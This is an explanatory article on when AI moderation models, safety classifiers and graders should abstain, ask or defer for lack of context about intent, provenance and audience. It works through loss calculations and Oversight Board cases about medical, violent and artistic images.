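# When an AI Judge Should Abstain for Lack of Context About Intent

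## Why some images cannot be judged from what they show

Content moderation means deciding whether a posted picture, video or piece of writing may stay up. AI models now do much of this work, and the companies that build chatbots and image generators use other models to check their products' output. An AI judge is a model that gives a verdict on content, for example that a post breaks a platform's rules or that a chatbot's answer was harmful. Often the judge needs only the content itself, but for some images the rules make the verdict depend on facts the image does not show. Familiar examples are medical photographs, pictures of the dead and nude art.

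A cancer charity might post a close-up photograph of a woman's bare breast with a lesion beside the nipple, and a caption on which changes should send a woman to her doctor. Meta's *Adult nudity and sexual activity*, its nudity policy for Facebook and Instagram, allows visible female nipples only in a few contexts, such as health, breastfeeding and protest, so the charity's post stays up with a label. If a man posts the same file with a leering caption to a group that trades nude pictures, the health context is gone and Meta removes the post.

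Or take a photograph of bodies in a morgue, with gunshot wounds in plain view. A human rights group posts it as evidence of a massacre. Under Meta's *Violent and Graphic Content*, a picture of the aftermath of a violent death stays up behind a warning screen, for adults only. Another account posts the same photograph with a caption that relishes the deaths. Meta classes such a caption as a sadistic remark and takes the post down. (There is a wrinkle. The rule on sadistic remarks exempts imagery in a medical context, with surgery as the example, so somebody has to decide whether a morgue is a medical place.)

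Suppose a museum posts a photograph of an oil painting of a reclining nude with visible genitals. Meta treats the image as real-world art and shows it to adults, with a label. If someone else posts an AI-generated picture that looks just like the museum's, Meta removes it, because the company removes AI-generated and other digital nudity whether or not it looks like a photograph. The outcome depends on whether a physical painting exists, not on either poster's motives.

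### Provenance, purpose and audience

Context here means facts outside the image or text that can change the verdict. Provenance is who made an image, when and where they made it, and how anyone has altered it since. Purpose is why somebody shared it, whether to treat a patient, report a crime, condemn it, teach, arouse or celebrate. Audience is who will see it. The verdict on the painted nude depends on provenance, and the verdict on the morgue photograph depends on purpose. Audience would matter if the charity paid to promote its picture of the lesion. Meta's *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* page for advertisers bars nudity from ads even where Meta would allow it in an ordinary post, and advertisers who show a nipple in a health context must aim the ad at adults. The same photograph, shared with the same good intentions, would therefore break the rules if the charity aimed the ad at sixteen-year-olds.

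Some of these facts are easier to get than others. A platform generally knows something about its audience, such as the ages users have given and whether a post is an ad. Provenance can leave a trail, such as an earlier copy, a museum catalogue, or data the camera wrote into the file. Purpose is harder because it is a state of mind, which a judge has to infer from signs such as the caption, the account's other posts, or the poster's answer when asked. Any of these signs can mislead. A nurse may post the lesion with no caption, and the man in the nude-picture group can add the caption "for medical education."

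In *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina*, a ruling by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, Meta explained that it does not ask its reviewers to infer a speaker's intent, though they may consider intent that is "clear on the face of the content". In an earlier Board ruling, *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022), Meta said that guesses about intent introduce subjectivity and bias and are hard to make consistently at scale. Instructions to AI judges differ on whether to infer intent. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) includes a moderation rule whose nudity category covers only images that lack "any sexual intent", so a model that applies it must judge someone's intent. The grading instructions in *FVH-Bench* (2026), a safety test for image generators, forbid the grader to "invent intent, provenance, authenticity,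 or missing facts".

*RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test set for moderation models, defines a case as decidable when the available evidence and the rules fix one verdict, and as underdetermined when a missing fact about context could change the verdict. It determines this by working out which rules a case triggers. The missing facts it uses concern audience and purpose, but it notes that this list is not exhaustive, and the painted nude is a good reason to add provenance. Some rules can never be applied from the image alone because they depend on facts the image doesn't contain. Meta's *Community Standards* have a category for content that requires additional information or context to enforce, and one rule in it could cover the morgue photograph. Under that rule, Meta removes imagery of a violent death if a relative asks and a death certificate, news report or similar source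 confirms the death.

Whether a case is decidable depends on the rules as well as the evidence, so a company can make a doubtful case decidable by writing a default. Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* policy, which governs posts about terrorist groups and similar organizations, requires users to make their intent clear, and where it is unclear "we default to removing content". *FVH-Bench* has the opposite default, under which an image breaks the policy only if visible evidence supports a violation. Either default always gives the judge an answer, but the judge still lacks the missing fact, and the default only settles in advance who is harmed by that. Under Meta's rule it is the reporter who forgot to add a caption, a result that worried the Oversight Board in the Taliban case, and under the *FVH-Bench* rule it is anyone harmed by an image that stays up.

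### Three forms of AI judge

The most common AI judge is the moderation model, which decides whether a post on a platform stays up, comes down or goes to a human reviewer. Machines now make most moderation decisions, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. A moderation model can at least be given context, because the platform holds the caption, the account and the comments, even if its engineers have not connected all of them to the model.

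A safety classifier is a filter that a developer adds to its own product. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes one that takes two inputs, a policy written by the developer and a piece of content, and labels the content under that policy. The classifier does not have any context that the developer leaves out of those inputs.

The third form is the grader, a model that marks another model's output, usually in a safety test or during training. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) calls such judges the primary way to evaluate safety at scale. In the standard set-up it describes, the judge receives a user's request, a written safety policy and, in some versions, the chatbot's reply, then returns a label of safe or unsafe. There is no label for "cannot tell", so the judge gives a verdict even when it lacks the information to decide.

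Graders are also the worst placed of the three to know a request's purpose, because they typically read only the transcript. Suppose a user asks an image generator for a realistic picture of a gunshot victim on a mortuary table. The user might teach forensic medicine or might want to send the picture to a grieving family, and the request would read the same either way. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) distinguishes a "context-blind" grader, which rates an answer as if for a generic user, from a "context-aware" one, which also gets a profile of the person who asked. The paper studies advice on health and money, where the missing fact is how vulnerable the user is, but a grader that doesn't know a user's purpose has the same kind of problem. Many test prompts were written by researchers and had no real user behind them, so there is no purpose to discover unless the researcher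 writes one in.

### What a judge can do besides rule

An AI judge has five honest responses to a hard case.

| Response | What the judge does | With the photograph of the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Gives a verdict | Leaves the post up with a label, or removes it |
| Take a provisional measure | Applies a reversible step short of removal | Puts a warning screen over it until someone settles the case |
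| Ask | Requests a specific missing fact before ruling | Asks the poster where the photograph came from |
| Defer | Passes the case to another judge, human or machine, who is expected to do better | Sends it to a reviewer who can see the account's other posts |
| Abstain | Gives no verdict and states that the evidence does not settle one | Reports that the verdict depends on purpose and that nothing shows the purpose |

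A judge can combine them, for instance by covering the photograph while it waits for an answer. The tools for provisional measures already exist. Meta's *Taking action* sorts the company's enforcement into removing content, reducing its distribution and informing viewers with warnings. But a warning screen is provisional only if somebody comes back to the case. The human rights group's morgue photograph sits behind one permanently, as the final verdict.

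An AI judge that replies "More context needed" is abstaining. To ask a question that someone can answer, it has to name the fact it needs, as in "Did the woman in this photograph agree to its publication?" A question is worth asking when the answer could change what the judge does. Its value of information is how much the answer is expected to reduce the loss from the judge's decision.

Deferring helps only if the next judge has more facts, more skill or more authority. In the Argentine case, the Oversight Board found that an automated system had picked out one image from a poem spread over eight images, and that the human moderator who received it could see only that one. Handing the case to a person therefore achieved little.

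Abstaining doesn't solve the practical problem, because the post is still either up or down and someone has to take responsibility for that. It also makes a judge's record harder to interpret. Coverage is the share of cases on which a judge gives a verdict, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. A judge can keep its selective risk very low by abstaining on almost every case.

Refusing, which means declining a task because it is harmful or forbidden, can look the same from outside as abstaining. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, say that a model that refuses declines for safety reasons even though it may be able to comply, while a model that abstains lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer. A model that will not examine the picture of the lesion because it contains nudity has refused. If it examines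 the picture and reports that the verdict depends on who posted it and why, it has abstained. Researchers use these terms loosely. *RefusalBench* (2025), for example, uses "selective refusal" for withholding an answer when the supplied information is defective, which is abstaining by the definition above. A developer who counts both as "no answer" cannot tell whether a model declined because of the nudity or because it lacked evidence.

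### Four causes of doubt

At least four problems can make a judge unsure, and a remedy for one is often useless for the others. Knowing only that a judge is unsure is therefore not enough to decide what it should do.

The context needed to judge an image may be missing. For example, an image of a lesion may appear with no caption on an account opened the day before. A larger model would not help, because the image doesn't show why it was posted. Someone has to find that out by asking the poster or tracing an earlier copy, and until then abstaining or taking a provisional measure makes sense.

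Sometimes an image includes the necessary context, but the classifier doesn't read it. The Oversight Board describes an Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms that a nudity classifier removed even though the image had the words "Breast Cancer" at the top in Portuguese. There was no need to ask the poster about her purpose, because she had already stated it in the text.

The judge may also lack the ability to decide the case. It has the facts and has considered them, but it cannot tell a tumour from a bruise, or it misses the irony in a caption. It should then defer to a specialist or a stronger model. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar division for models that answer questions, and matches each source of doubt to a remedy: a search when documents are missing, longer reasoning or a larger model when the model lacks ability,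 and a clarifying question when the query is ambiguous.

The remaining cause is that people disagree about the standard even when they have all the facts. Oversight Board members reviewed the same file but split over footage of an attack in Nigeria that a user had posted with shooting-related hashtags. A majority noted that commenters took the post as an effort to raise awareness and that the user's replies were sympathetic to the victims, while a minority thought that adding such hashtags appeared sadistic. *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) describes this kind of doubt as resolvable "only by specifying which values to prioritize". No model, however good, can do that by examining the post more closely. Someone with the authority to set those priorities has to do so or rewrite the rule, and the Board wanted the rule on sadistic remarks clarified.

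Disagreement about the standard is easy to confuse with missing context, because in both cases reasonable people give different verdicts. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, an insult that members of the insulted group have taken over for their own use. Whether a post containing one is hate speech depends on who wrote it, so two reviewers who disagree about the post may be imagining different authors. If telling them who wrote it ends the disagreement, it was about a fact; if it doesn't, they probably disagree about the rule or about values.

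A judge's confidence score is a single number that does not make these distinctions, and it can be high on the posts that people argue over. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that a platform that sends only low-confidence posts to human reviewers may keep satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language away from the people best able to judge them.

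## Theory: when withholding a verdict is the best choice

Suppose an AI judge has to rule on an uncaptioned video of a man dying in a street. The platform's rules allow such footage when someone shares it to report or condemn the violence, and forbid it when someone shares it for pleasure. From similar posts, the judge estimates a probability of 0.3 that this one breaks the rules. On the platform's scale of harm, leaving up a post that breaks the rules is a loss of 6, and removing one that complies is a loss of 10. A correct verdict has no loss. Deferring to a human reviewer is a loss of 1, from wages and delay, and asking the poster a question is a loss of 0.5. The numbers are invented, but any platform that sets a threshold for removal has implicitly chosen a ratio between the losses from the two kinds of wrong verdict.

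The expected loss of an action is its average loss over many posts like this one. Leaving the video up has an expected loss of 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, and removing it has one of 0.7 × 10 = 7. A judge that has to rule should therefore leave the video up, and it will be wrong on three in ten such posts.

### Chow's rule

Suppose for now that the judge can defer to a reviewer who is always right. Deferring has a loss of 1, which is less than the best verdict's expected loss of 1.8, so the judge should defer. This is an instance of Chow's rule, which says to withhold the verdict when the expected loss of the best verdict exceeds the loss from withholding. C. K. Chow worked out the rule in papers published in 1957 and 1970. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) counts them among the earliest studies of classifiers that may decline to classify.

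If a post breaks the rules with probability p, the expected loss is 6p for leaving it up and 10(1 − p) for removing it. Leaving it up has the lower expected loss until p reaches 0.625, where both are 3.75, and removing it has the lower expected loss above that. The judge should defer when both expected losses are greater than 1. The loss for leaving the post up is greater than 1 when p is above 1/6, and the loss for removing it is greater than 1 when p is below 0.9, so the judge should defer when p is between 1/6 and 0.9.

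| Probability of a violation | Leave up | Remove | Defer to a perfect reviewer | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 9 | 1 | Leave up |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 7 | 1 | Defer |
| 0.625 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 1 | Defer |
| 0.95 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 1 | Remove |

No other rule does better, because the platform's total loss is the sum of its losses on single posts, and what the judge does with one post doesn't change the loss on another. Taking the action with the lowest loss on each post therefore gives the lowest total. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the rule for any finite number of possible verdicts and any table of losses.

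In the textbook version, every error has a loss of 1 and withholding has a loss of c, so the judge should predict only if it is at least 1 − c confident. This rule can mislead a platform whose two errors have different losses. Here the judge may leave a post up once it is about 83% sure that the post complies, but it needs to be 90% sure of a violation before it removes one. A single cut-off at 90% confidence would send a post with p = 0.12 to a reviewer at a loss of 1, although leaving it up has an expected loss of only 0.72. If deferring had a loss greater than 3.75, it would never be the best choice, and the judge should always either leave the post up or remove it.

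All of this assumes that the judge's probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. In the video example, if the judge puts p at 0.1 when the true figure is 0.3, it leaves the post up and the platform loses 1.8 on average when it could have lost 1.

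*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen et al., 2026) applies the same comparison at every step of a language model's written reasoning. The model stops when the expected reward from carrying on falls below a fixed reward for abstaining, which represents the value of passing the problem to a person or a stronger model. One small model got 43% of a set of olympiad mathematics problems right. Under this rule, it answered only a tenth of them and got 91% of those right. The answers to these problems follow from the question and can be checked, so the doubt is about the model's ability. Using a fixed reward also means treating the fallback as equally valuable on every problem, an assumption that matters a great deal for moderation.

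### When reviewers are scarce

A platform may know how many reviewers it employs but not how to weigh an hour of their time against harm. Selective prediction does not require that comparison. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's formulation, a judge has two parts, a classifier that picks the verdict and a selection function that decides whether to give it. The designer fixes either the coverage or the selective risk and tries to optimize the other.

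The optimal strategy has the same form as Chow's, although the problem looks different. Franc and colleagues prove that this holds whether the designer sets a penalty for withholding, a limit on selective risk or a minimum coverage. In each version, the judge picks the verdict with the lowest expected loss and withholds it if that loss is above a threshold. When the loss is exactly at the threshold, the judge may have to decide at random, with a set probability, to hit the target. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits Chow's 1957 paper with the optimal rule for two of these versions, the fixed penalty and the minimum coverage, which it states as a cap on how often the classifier may abstain.

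A platform that can review only one post in twenty should rank its posts by the expected loss of the best verdict and send the top twentieth to reviewers. The resulting threshold is the price the platform implicitly puts on a review. If the threshold is 3, the judge defers only when p is between 0.5 and 0.7. It leaves the video of the dying man up at an expected loss of 1.8, even though a perfect reviewer costing 1 would have been worth having. A low deferral rate may just mean that the platform hired too few reviewers.

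El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove a stronger result about a judge that gives a verdict only when all the classifiers that fit the training data agree. If the set of candidate classifiers is finite, this judge never errs, and its coverage approaches 100% as the training set grows. This coverage isn't guaranteed for an infinite set. For classifiers that separate the classes with a straight line or flat surface, there are distributions of cases on which a judge that must never err has to abstain every time. Missing context undermines even the finite result, because the theorem assumes that the input determines the right verdict, and the video does not. If the training set holds only copies posted by news agencies, every classifier that fits the data will agree that the file may stay up, and the judge will wrongly give that verdict when someone posts the file for pleasure.

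### What the next judge knows

Chow's penalty of 1 for abstaining makes sense only if the reviewer is perfect. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaces this fixed penalty with the reviewer's expected loss on each case. The paper calls this learning to defer, and shows that the older approach is the special case in which the reviewer's loss is the same on every example. In the paper's example, a model that screens for melanoma does badly on tumours without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its doubts.

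Suppose the reviewer in the running example has a queue that displays only the video. The reviewer then faces the same probability of 0.3 and, acting sensibly, leaves the post up. The platform still expects to lose 1.8 and also pays 1 for the review, so the expected loss from deferring is now 2.8. At any value of p, if the reviewer has the same facts as the judge and interprets them equally well, the expected loss from deferring equals that of the best verdict plus the review fee.

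Real reviewers fall somewhere between these extremes. If a reviewer misses a share a of violations and wrongly removes a share b of innocent posts, the expected loss from deferring the video is 1 + 1.8a + 7b. Deferring is better than leaving the video up only when 1.8a + 7b is below 0.8. It is therefore worthwhile with a reviewer who never removes innocent posts but misses up to 44% of violations, and not with one who catches every violation but wrongly removes more than about 11% of innocent posts. Overall accuracy would hide this difference because it combines both kinds of error.

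Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat the simpler case in which all errors are equally bad and deferring carries no penalty. The judge should then defer exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the judge's own best verdict. They allow the expert to have information that the model lacks, and content moderation is one of their motivating applications. They also show why it can be a mistake to build the judge first and add deferral afterwards. In their toy example, the data fall into two groups, the expert is perfect on the larger group, and the model can only draw straight boundaries. A model trained for overall accuracy tries to fit both groups and fits neither. If the model is instead trained together with its rule for deferring, it leaves the larger group to the expert and learns to judge the smaller one well.

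*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) describes a test that a platform could use to find out whether its reviewers know anything that its judge doesn't. If a doctor can tell apart two patients whose chest X-rays are identical, the doctor must be using information that is not in the X-ray. Identical X-rays are very rare, so the test instead groups patients who look alike to every model in a chosen class, and checks whether the doctor's predictions still correlate with the true diagnoses within a group. If they do, combining the doctor's predictions with the model's provably lowers the error. In the paper's experiment on collapsed lungs, doctors did no better than the algorithms on average, but their judgment improved the predictions for a subset that made up nearly 30% of patients.

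A platform could do the same with a thousand videos that its judge scored near 0.3. It would need to investigate each video thoroughly to establish the right verdict, then check whether reviewers working from the ordinary queue had separated the violations from the rest. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) points out that an expert can predict poorly overall and still add information, because the expert sees features that the algorithm was not given. Comparing the reviewers' overall accuracy with the judge's would therefore not show whether the reviewers add information.

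A platform can also change what the reviewer sees. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) have the system choose the expert and the expert's information together. Experts should then be compared with each using their best source of information, after fees, and one who looks poor without help can turn out to be the lowest-cost choice. Suppose that for another 0.3 the platform can show the reviewer the account's other posts, and that these settle the purpose. Deferring the video then costs 1.3 instead of 2.8, which makes it better than leaving the video up, even though the reviewer's skill hasn't changed.

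### What a question is worth

If the missing fact is the poster's purpose, the cheapest source may be the poster. Let the judge ask "Why did you post this?" for 0.5. The value of the answer, before paying for it, is

value of information = (lowest expected loss now) − (average, over the possible answers, of the lowest expected loss after hearing each one)

and the judge should ask when this exceeds the cost of asking. A perfectly reliable answer would bring the loss on the video from 1.8 to zero, so it is worth 1.8. That is also the most the platform should pay for any reviewer, investigation or record search on this post. Asking which phone recorded the video is probably worth nothing, since no answer would change the verdict.

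People who post such a video for pleasure have a reason to lie about it. Suppose that honest posters tell the truth, that a share q of violators claim an innocent purpose, and that the judge believes every answer. The judge then correctly removes the posts of violators who confess but leaves up the liars' posts, which adds an expected loss of 0.3 × q × 6 = 1.8q. The total expected loss from asking is therefore 0.5 + 1.8q.

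Asking beats leaving the post up when 0.5 + 1.8q is less than 1.8, where q is the share of violators who lie. This holds for any q below about 0.72, so the question can be worth asking even if most violators lie. Asking beats the perfect reviewer only when 0.5 + 1.8q is less than 1, which requires q below about 0.28. Against a reviewer who sees only the video, at 2.8, asking is better whatever q is. If no violators lie, the total is 0.5 and the answer is worth its full 1.8. If they all lie, the answer is worth nothing, because the judge hears the same story from everyone and its probability stays at 0.3.

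A judge that would have a perfect reviewer check every innocent-sounding reply should skip the question and send the case straight to the reviewer. Asking first incurs a loss of 0.5 for the question plus 1 for each reply reviewed. At least 70% of posters will give an innocent-sounding reply, so the average loss is at least 1.2 per case, compared with 1 for going straight to the reviewer.

The judge also needs a rule for posters who don't reply. If it removes their videos, and a share s of honest posters never sees the message, the expected loss rises by 7s. If one honest poster in ten misses the message, that adds 0.7 and brings the expected loss from asking to 1.2, even if nobody lies. Leaving the videos up avoids this added loss, but q must then include violators who don't reply as well as those who lie. With these numbers, leaving the videos up is usually better, because wrongly removing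 a video causes a larger loss than wrongly leaving one up, and because most posters are honest.

How useful a question is also depends on how unsure the judge was before asking. If answers are truthful, the judge should ask about a post when p is between 1/12 and 0.95, and otherwise give a verdict immediately.

### The same score can call for opposite actions

A second video shows an accident in dark, shaky footage, and the platform bans visible dismemberment whatever the purpose. The judge can't make out the injury and again puts the probability of a violation at 0.3. A trained reviewer with a good screen can see at once what happened to the victim's arm. The footage fully determines the verdict, but the judge isn't good enough at interpreting the footage to reach it. Suppose q is 0.2 for the question about purpose.

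| Action | Dying man, purpose unknown | Dark footage, injury hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| Leave up | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Remove | 7 | 7 |
| Defer to a skilled reviewer who sees only the video | 2.8 | 1 |
| Ask why the poster shared it | 0.86 | 2.3 |

The best action is to ask about the first video and defer on the second. Asking about the second adds a loss of 0.5 with no benefit, because the poster's motives don't affect whether the ban applies. The confidence score is 0.3 for both videos, so a rule that uses only the score must treat them the same way. If the two kinds of video were equally common, the best such rule would be to ask every time, with an average loss of 1.58. Choosing the action based on the cause of doubt would reduce the average loss to 0.93.

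A more accurate score would not close the gap, because both scores are already accurate, and three in ten of each kind of video do break the rules. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, lists missing features among the reasons why a classifier cannot separate two classes, and notes that more training data will not help. The survey distinguishes "novelty", which covers unfamiliar inputs, from "ambiguity", which covers both missing features and models too simple for the task. A more flexible model might fix the latter problem. A single measure of ambiguity therefore mixes doubt that a better judge would resolve with doubt that the best possible judge would share.

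The judge also needs to estimate how its verdict would change under each possible answer. For the video of the dying man, "a reporter posted it to document the killing" would lower the probability to near zero, and "he posted it with a joke to a gore forum" would raise it to near one. For the dark footage, both statements leave it at 0.3. The formula for the value of information uses these same conditional probabilities, so a judge that can calculate the value of a question can also distinguish the two videos, while a judge that returns only a score can do neither.

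### Abstaining leaves the post up or down

The textbook model assigns a fixed loss to withholding a verdict and ignores what happens afterward. On a platform, if the judge abstains on the video and nobody follows up, the video either stays up, at an expected loss of 1.8, or stays down, at 7. These are the same losses as for the two verdicts the judge declined to give. Madras and colleagues point out more generally that a decision-maker must eventually decide every case, whether or not the model abstains.

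The default matters even when a perfect reviewer will settle the case, because the review takes time. Let d be the share of the harm that occurs before the reviewer decides. For a post that spreads quickly, d could be large because most of the views may come in the first few hours. The loss from deferring is 1 + 1.8d if the video stays up during the review and 1 + 7d if it is down. When d is 0.2, these losses are 1.36 and 2.4, so deferring is better than leaving the video up without a review in the first case and worse in the second. Whether the judge should defer therefore depends on whether the video stays up during the review, which the judge may not know.

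A provisional measure is a third option while the case waits. Suppose a warning screen reduces the harm of a violating video from 6 to 2 and imposes a loss of 1 on an innocent poster through lost viewers. Its expected loss over the life of the post is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3, so screening the video until a perfect reviewer rules has an expected loss of 1 + 1.3d, or 1.26 when d is 0.2. This is the best of the three ways to wait, though the gain is small. A permanent screen with no review would have an expected loss of 1.3, so if the rules permit one, a review is worthwhile only when d is below about 0.23. Asking a question also involves a wait, and the 0.5 has to include any harm the post does before the answer comes.

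A written default also implies a judgment about how bad each error is. When p is 0.3, removing the post is the right default only if wrongly leaving it up is more than 7/3 times as bad as wrongly removing it. Meta removes posts about terrorist groups when the intent is unclear, and that rule may rest on such a judgment or on a higher estimate of p. In the running example the ratio is only 0.6, so the same default would be a bad mistake.

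When a grader abstains, a default still applies, even though no post is waiting for a decision. Suppose a grader reads 100 of a chatbot's answers, marks 60 safe and 10 unsafe, and abstains on 30. The developer will report an unsafe rate of 10% if abstentions count as safe, 14% if they are dropped, and 40% if they count as unsafe. Someone has to choose how to count them, and that choice could easily decide whether the chatbot passes its safety test.

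### Should the judge look at effects and ignore intent?

A critic could argue that the judge should rule on the post's likely effect on viewers rather than the poster's purpose, because viewers see the same dying man whoever posted the video, and nobody can observe a purpose directly. If the judge ruled on effects alone, most of the reason to ask about purpose or abstain would disappear.

Chatbot developers have moved some way towards this position. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI replaced training that made models refuse or comply according to the apparent intent of a request. The newer method rewards answers for being helpful, including indirectly, and penalises unsafe answers in proportion to the severity of the potential harm. GPT-5, which was trained this way, was safer than the earlier model o3 on dual-use requests, which can serve good or bad ends.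 Its remaining failures were less severe, and it was substantially more helpful. In that setting, paying less attention to intent improved both safety and helpfulness.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, offers related advice: a model that can't check who it is talking to should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that works best as a policy for all of them. If a thousand people post the video without a caption, 300 of them break the rules, so leaving every copy up produces a total loss of 1,800 and removing every copy produces a loss of 7,000. Leaving them up is the better policy, and the judge can choose it without deciding what any particular person intended.

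This is good advice, and it is the same calculation as at the start of the section, multiplied by a thousand. It finds the best single response to people whom the judge can't tell apart. But asking all of them is also a policy, with a total loss of 500 + 1,800q. It beats leaving everything up unless q, the share of violators who lie, exceeds about 72%. Thinking in policies is a reason to stop guessing at individual motives, but not to stop collecting evidence about them.

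The experience with safe completions applies only partly to moderation, because a chatbot writes its own answer, while a moderation model judges a finished video. A chatbot can give general information about a dangerous subject and omit the harmful steps, which helps a student without helping a poisoner. The closest a moderation model can come to a partial answer is a warning screen or an age limit, and neither changes whether the video was posted to gloat or to report news. Intent still matters for chatbots, too. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) holds a task fixed while varying the intent expressed in the prompt, and finds that some models look safe on average but behave inconsistently across the matched versions. It recommends full help for benign requests, limited help for dual-use ones and refusal for malicious ones, which requires a model to consider intent.

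For a judge that applies written rules, the main reply to the critic is that many of those rules make exceptions for purpose, such as Meta's exception for nudity in a health context. A judge that ignored purpose might enforce a better policy, but not the one that users agreed to and that an appeal body will apply. Effects on the viewer don't settle exceptions based on provenance either, because the painted nude and its AI-generated copy look the same on screen.

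The critic can answer that the rules should change, which is a fair argument to have with the people who write them. Deleting the exception for news and condemnation would make the video of the dying man an easy case, since every copy would come down. The platform would no longer record any of those removals as errors, but seven in ten posters would still be reporting or condemning a killing, and removal would still cause an average loss of 7 per post under the original valuation.

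Effects enter the calculation through the losses. The 6 and the 10 are estimates of the harm to viewers, victims and posters from a wrong verdict, while purpose affects only the probability that a verdict is wrong under the rules. If the loss from wrongly sparing a video were 60 instead of 6, the expected loss would be 7 for removing it and 18 for leaving it up, and a judge that could not ask or defer should remove it without knowing why it was posted. The critic is also right about any setting in which most violators lie and no record can catch them. Once q passes 0.72, asking about purpose adds more expected loss than it prevents, and a judge with no better source should return to the verdict with the lowest expected loss across everyone who might have posted the video.

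## Case reports: medical, war and art images wrongly judged

In the worked example, the missing fact about the dying man's video was clear to the judge from the start. With real posts, somebody has to identify the missing fact afterwards from appeal rulings and news reports. These describe single cases in detail but can't be used to calculate an error rate. Four of the nine Oversight Board rulings below are summary decisions, which the Board writes only when Meta has already admitted a mistake, so they exclude posts that Meta judged correctly.

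### Medical photographs

In October 2020, a nudity classifier removed a breast cancer post from Instagram, although the post contained nearly everything a judge could need. The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* explains that a user in Brazil had posted a single image containing eight photographs of symptoms, each with a description underneath, such as "ripples" or "wounds". The image was pink, to match the "Pink October" awareness campaign, and a Portuguese title gave the subject. Five of the photographs showed nipples. The user wrote no separate caption, so all the evidence of purpose was inside the image.

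The classifier correctly detected nipples but missed the words that would have triggered an exception. Facebook, as Meta was then called, allowed nipples for breast cancer awareness. The user appealed, but the Board could not establish that any person had looked at the appeal. Facebook restored the post in December, after the Board took the case and long after the awareness month had ended. The company asked the Board to consider only the outcome, not whether a machine or a person had produced it. Preventing similar errors requires knowing which it was, since a person who read Portuguese would probably not have made this one.

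An option to abstain would have done little for this classifier, because its task was to detect nudity and the post did contain nudity. Sending the post to a Portuguese speaker or reading its text would have prevented the mistake. Meta later improved its detection of words in images, and the Oversight Board credits that change with sending 2,500 more posts to human reviewers in 30 days.

The errors were still occurring more than three years after that improvement. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) covers fifteen posts from October and November 2024. Six illustrated symptoms and urged readers to examine themselves. Five showed mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos, with hashtags such as #mastectomy. The other four showed nipples, with captions about the experience of having breast cancer. Meta restored all fifteen once the Board raised the cases, and acknowledges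 in its *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025) that every removal was an error.

A judge could probably have decided the mastectomy posts from the scars alone, because Meta allows nipples in that context. The illustrations both showed and described the symptoms. The personal stories depended more on their captions, because some of the photographs might have looked like ordinary nudity without them. No judge needed to ask any of the fifteen users a question. The Board does not say whether classifiers or people removed the posts, so it is unclear whether a classifier skipped the captions or a reviewer read them and misapplied the exception.

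A caption explaining a post's purpose may not protect it from removal. In the Oversight Board's *Breast Self-Exam* case, a user in Spain posted an animated video in 2014 with a caption saying that it taught women to check their breasts every month. Meta removed the video nine years later, for reasons the Board could not determine, and then restored it under the same breast cancer exception.

Other medical mistakes have little to do with purpose. A dermatology teacher in Brazil posted a video of someone peeling the skin from a hand, with a caption about the risk of infection. Meta removed it under its rule on graphic violence. The Oversight Board's *Graphic Content in Awareness-Raising Context* (2026) reports that Meta restored the video because it showed only surface-level flesh, with no organs, bone or muscle. The first judge had misread the injury. The teacher told the Board that the video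 was for students and healthcare workers, but the post complied with the rule regardless of its audience.

### Photographs for a doctor

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals to track the swelling, and a nurse asked the family to send pictures before a video appointment. A doctor used them to diagnose an infection and prescribed antibiotics. The father's phone also copied the pictures to Google's servers, where an AI model flagged them as possible child sexual abuse material. Google disabled his account two days after he took the pictures, and he lost his email, contacts, stored photographs and phone service, according to The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022).

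In this case, Google's model did lack context. The pictures did not show why the father had taken them, and the model had no access to the evidence, which was in the family's dealings with their health care provider. Kate Klonick, a law professor, told the newspaper that it is hard for companies to account for "things that are invisible in a photo", such as the photographer's intentions.

According to Google's *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*, a team of specialists reviews each newly flagged image before the company reports it. In this case the reviewers also judged the pictures to be abusive. Google told The New York Times that the reviewers had seen no rash or redness, and that it had consulted paediatricians to help reviewers recognize medical conditions. That advice might have helped with an obvious rash, but reviewers could not have learned from it that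 a nurse had asked for the pictures. Deferring to people who have the same image and little else is the weak form of deferral described in the previous section.

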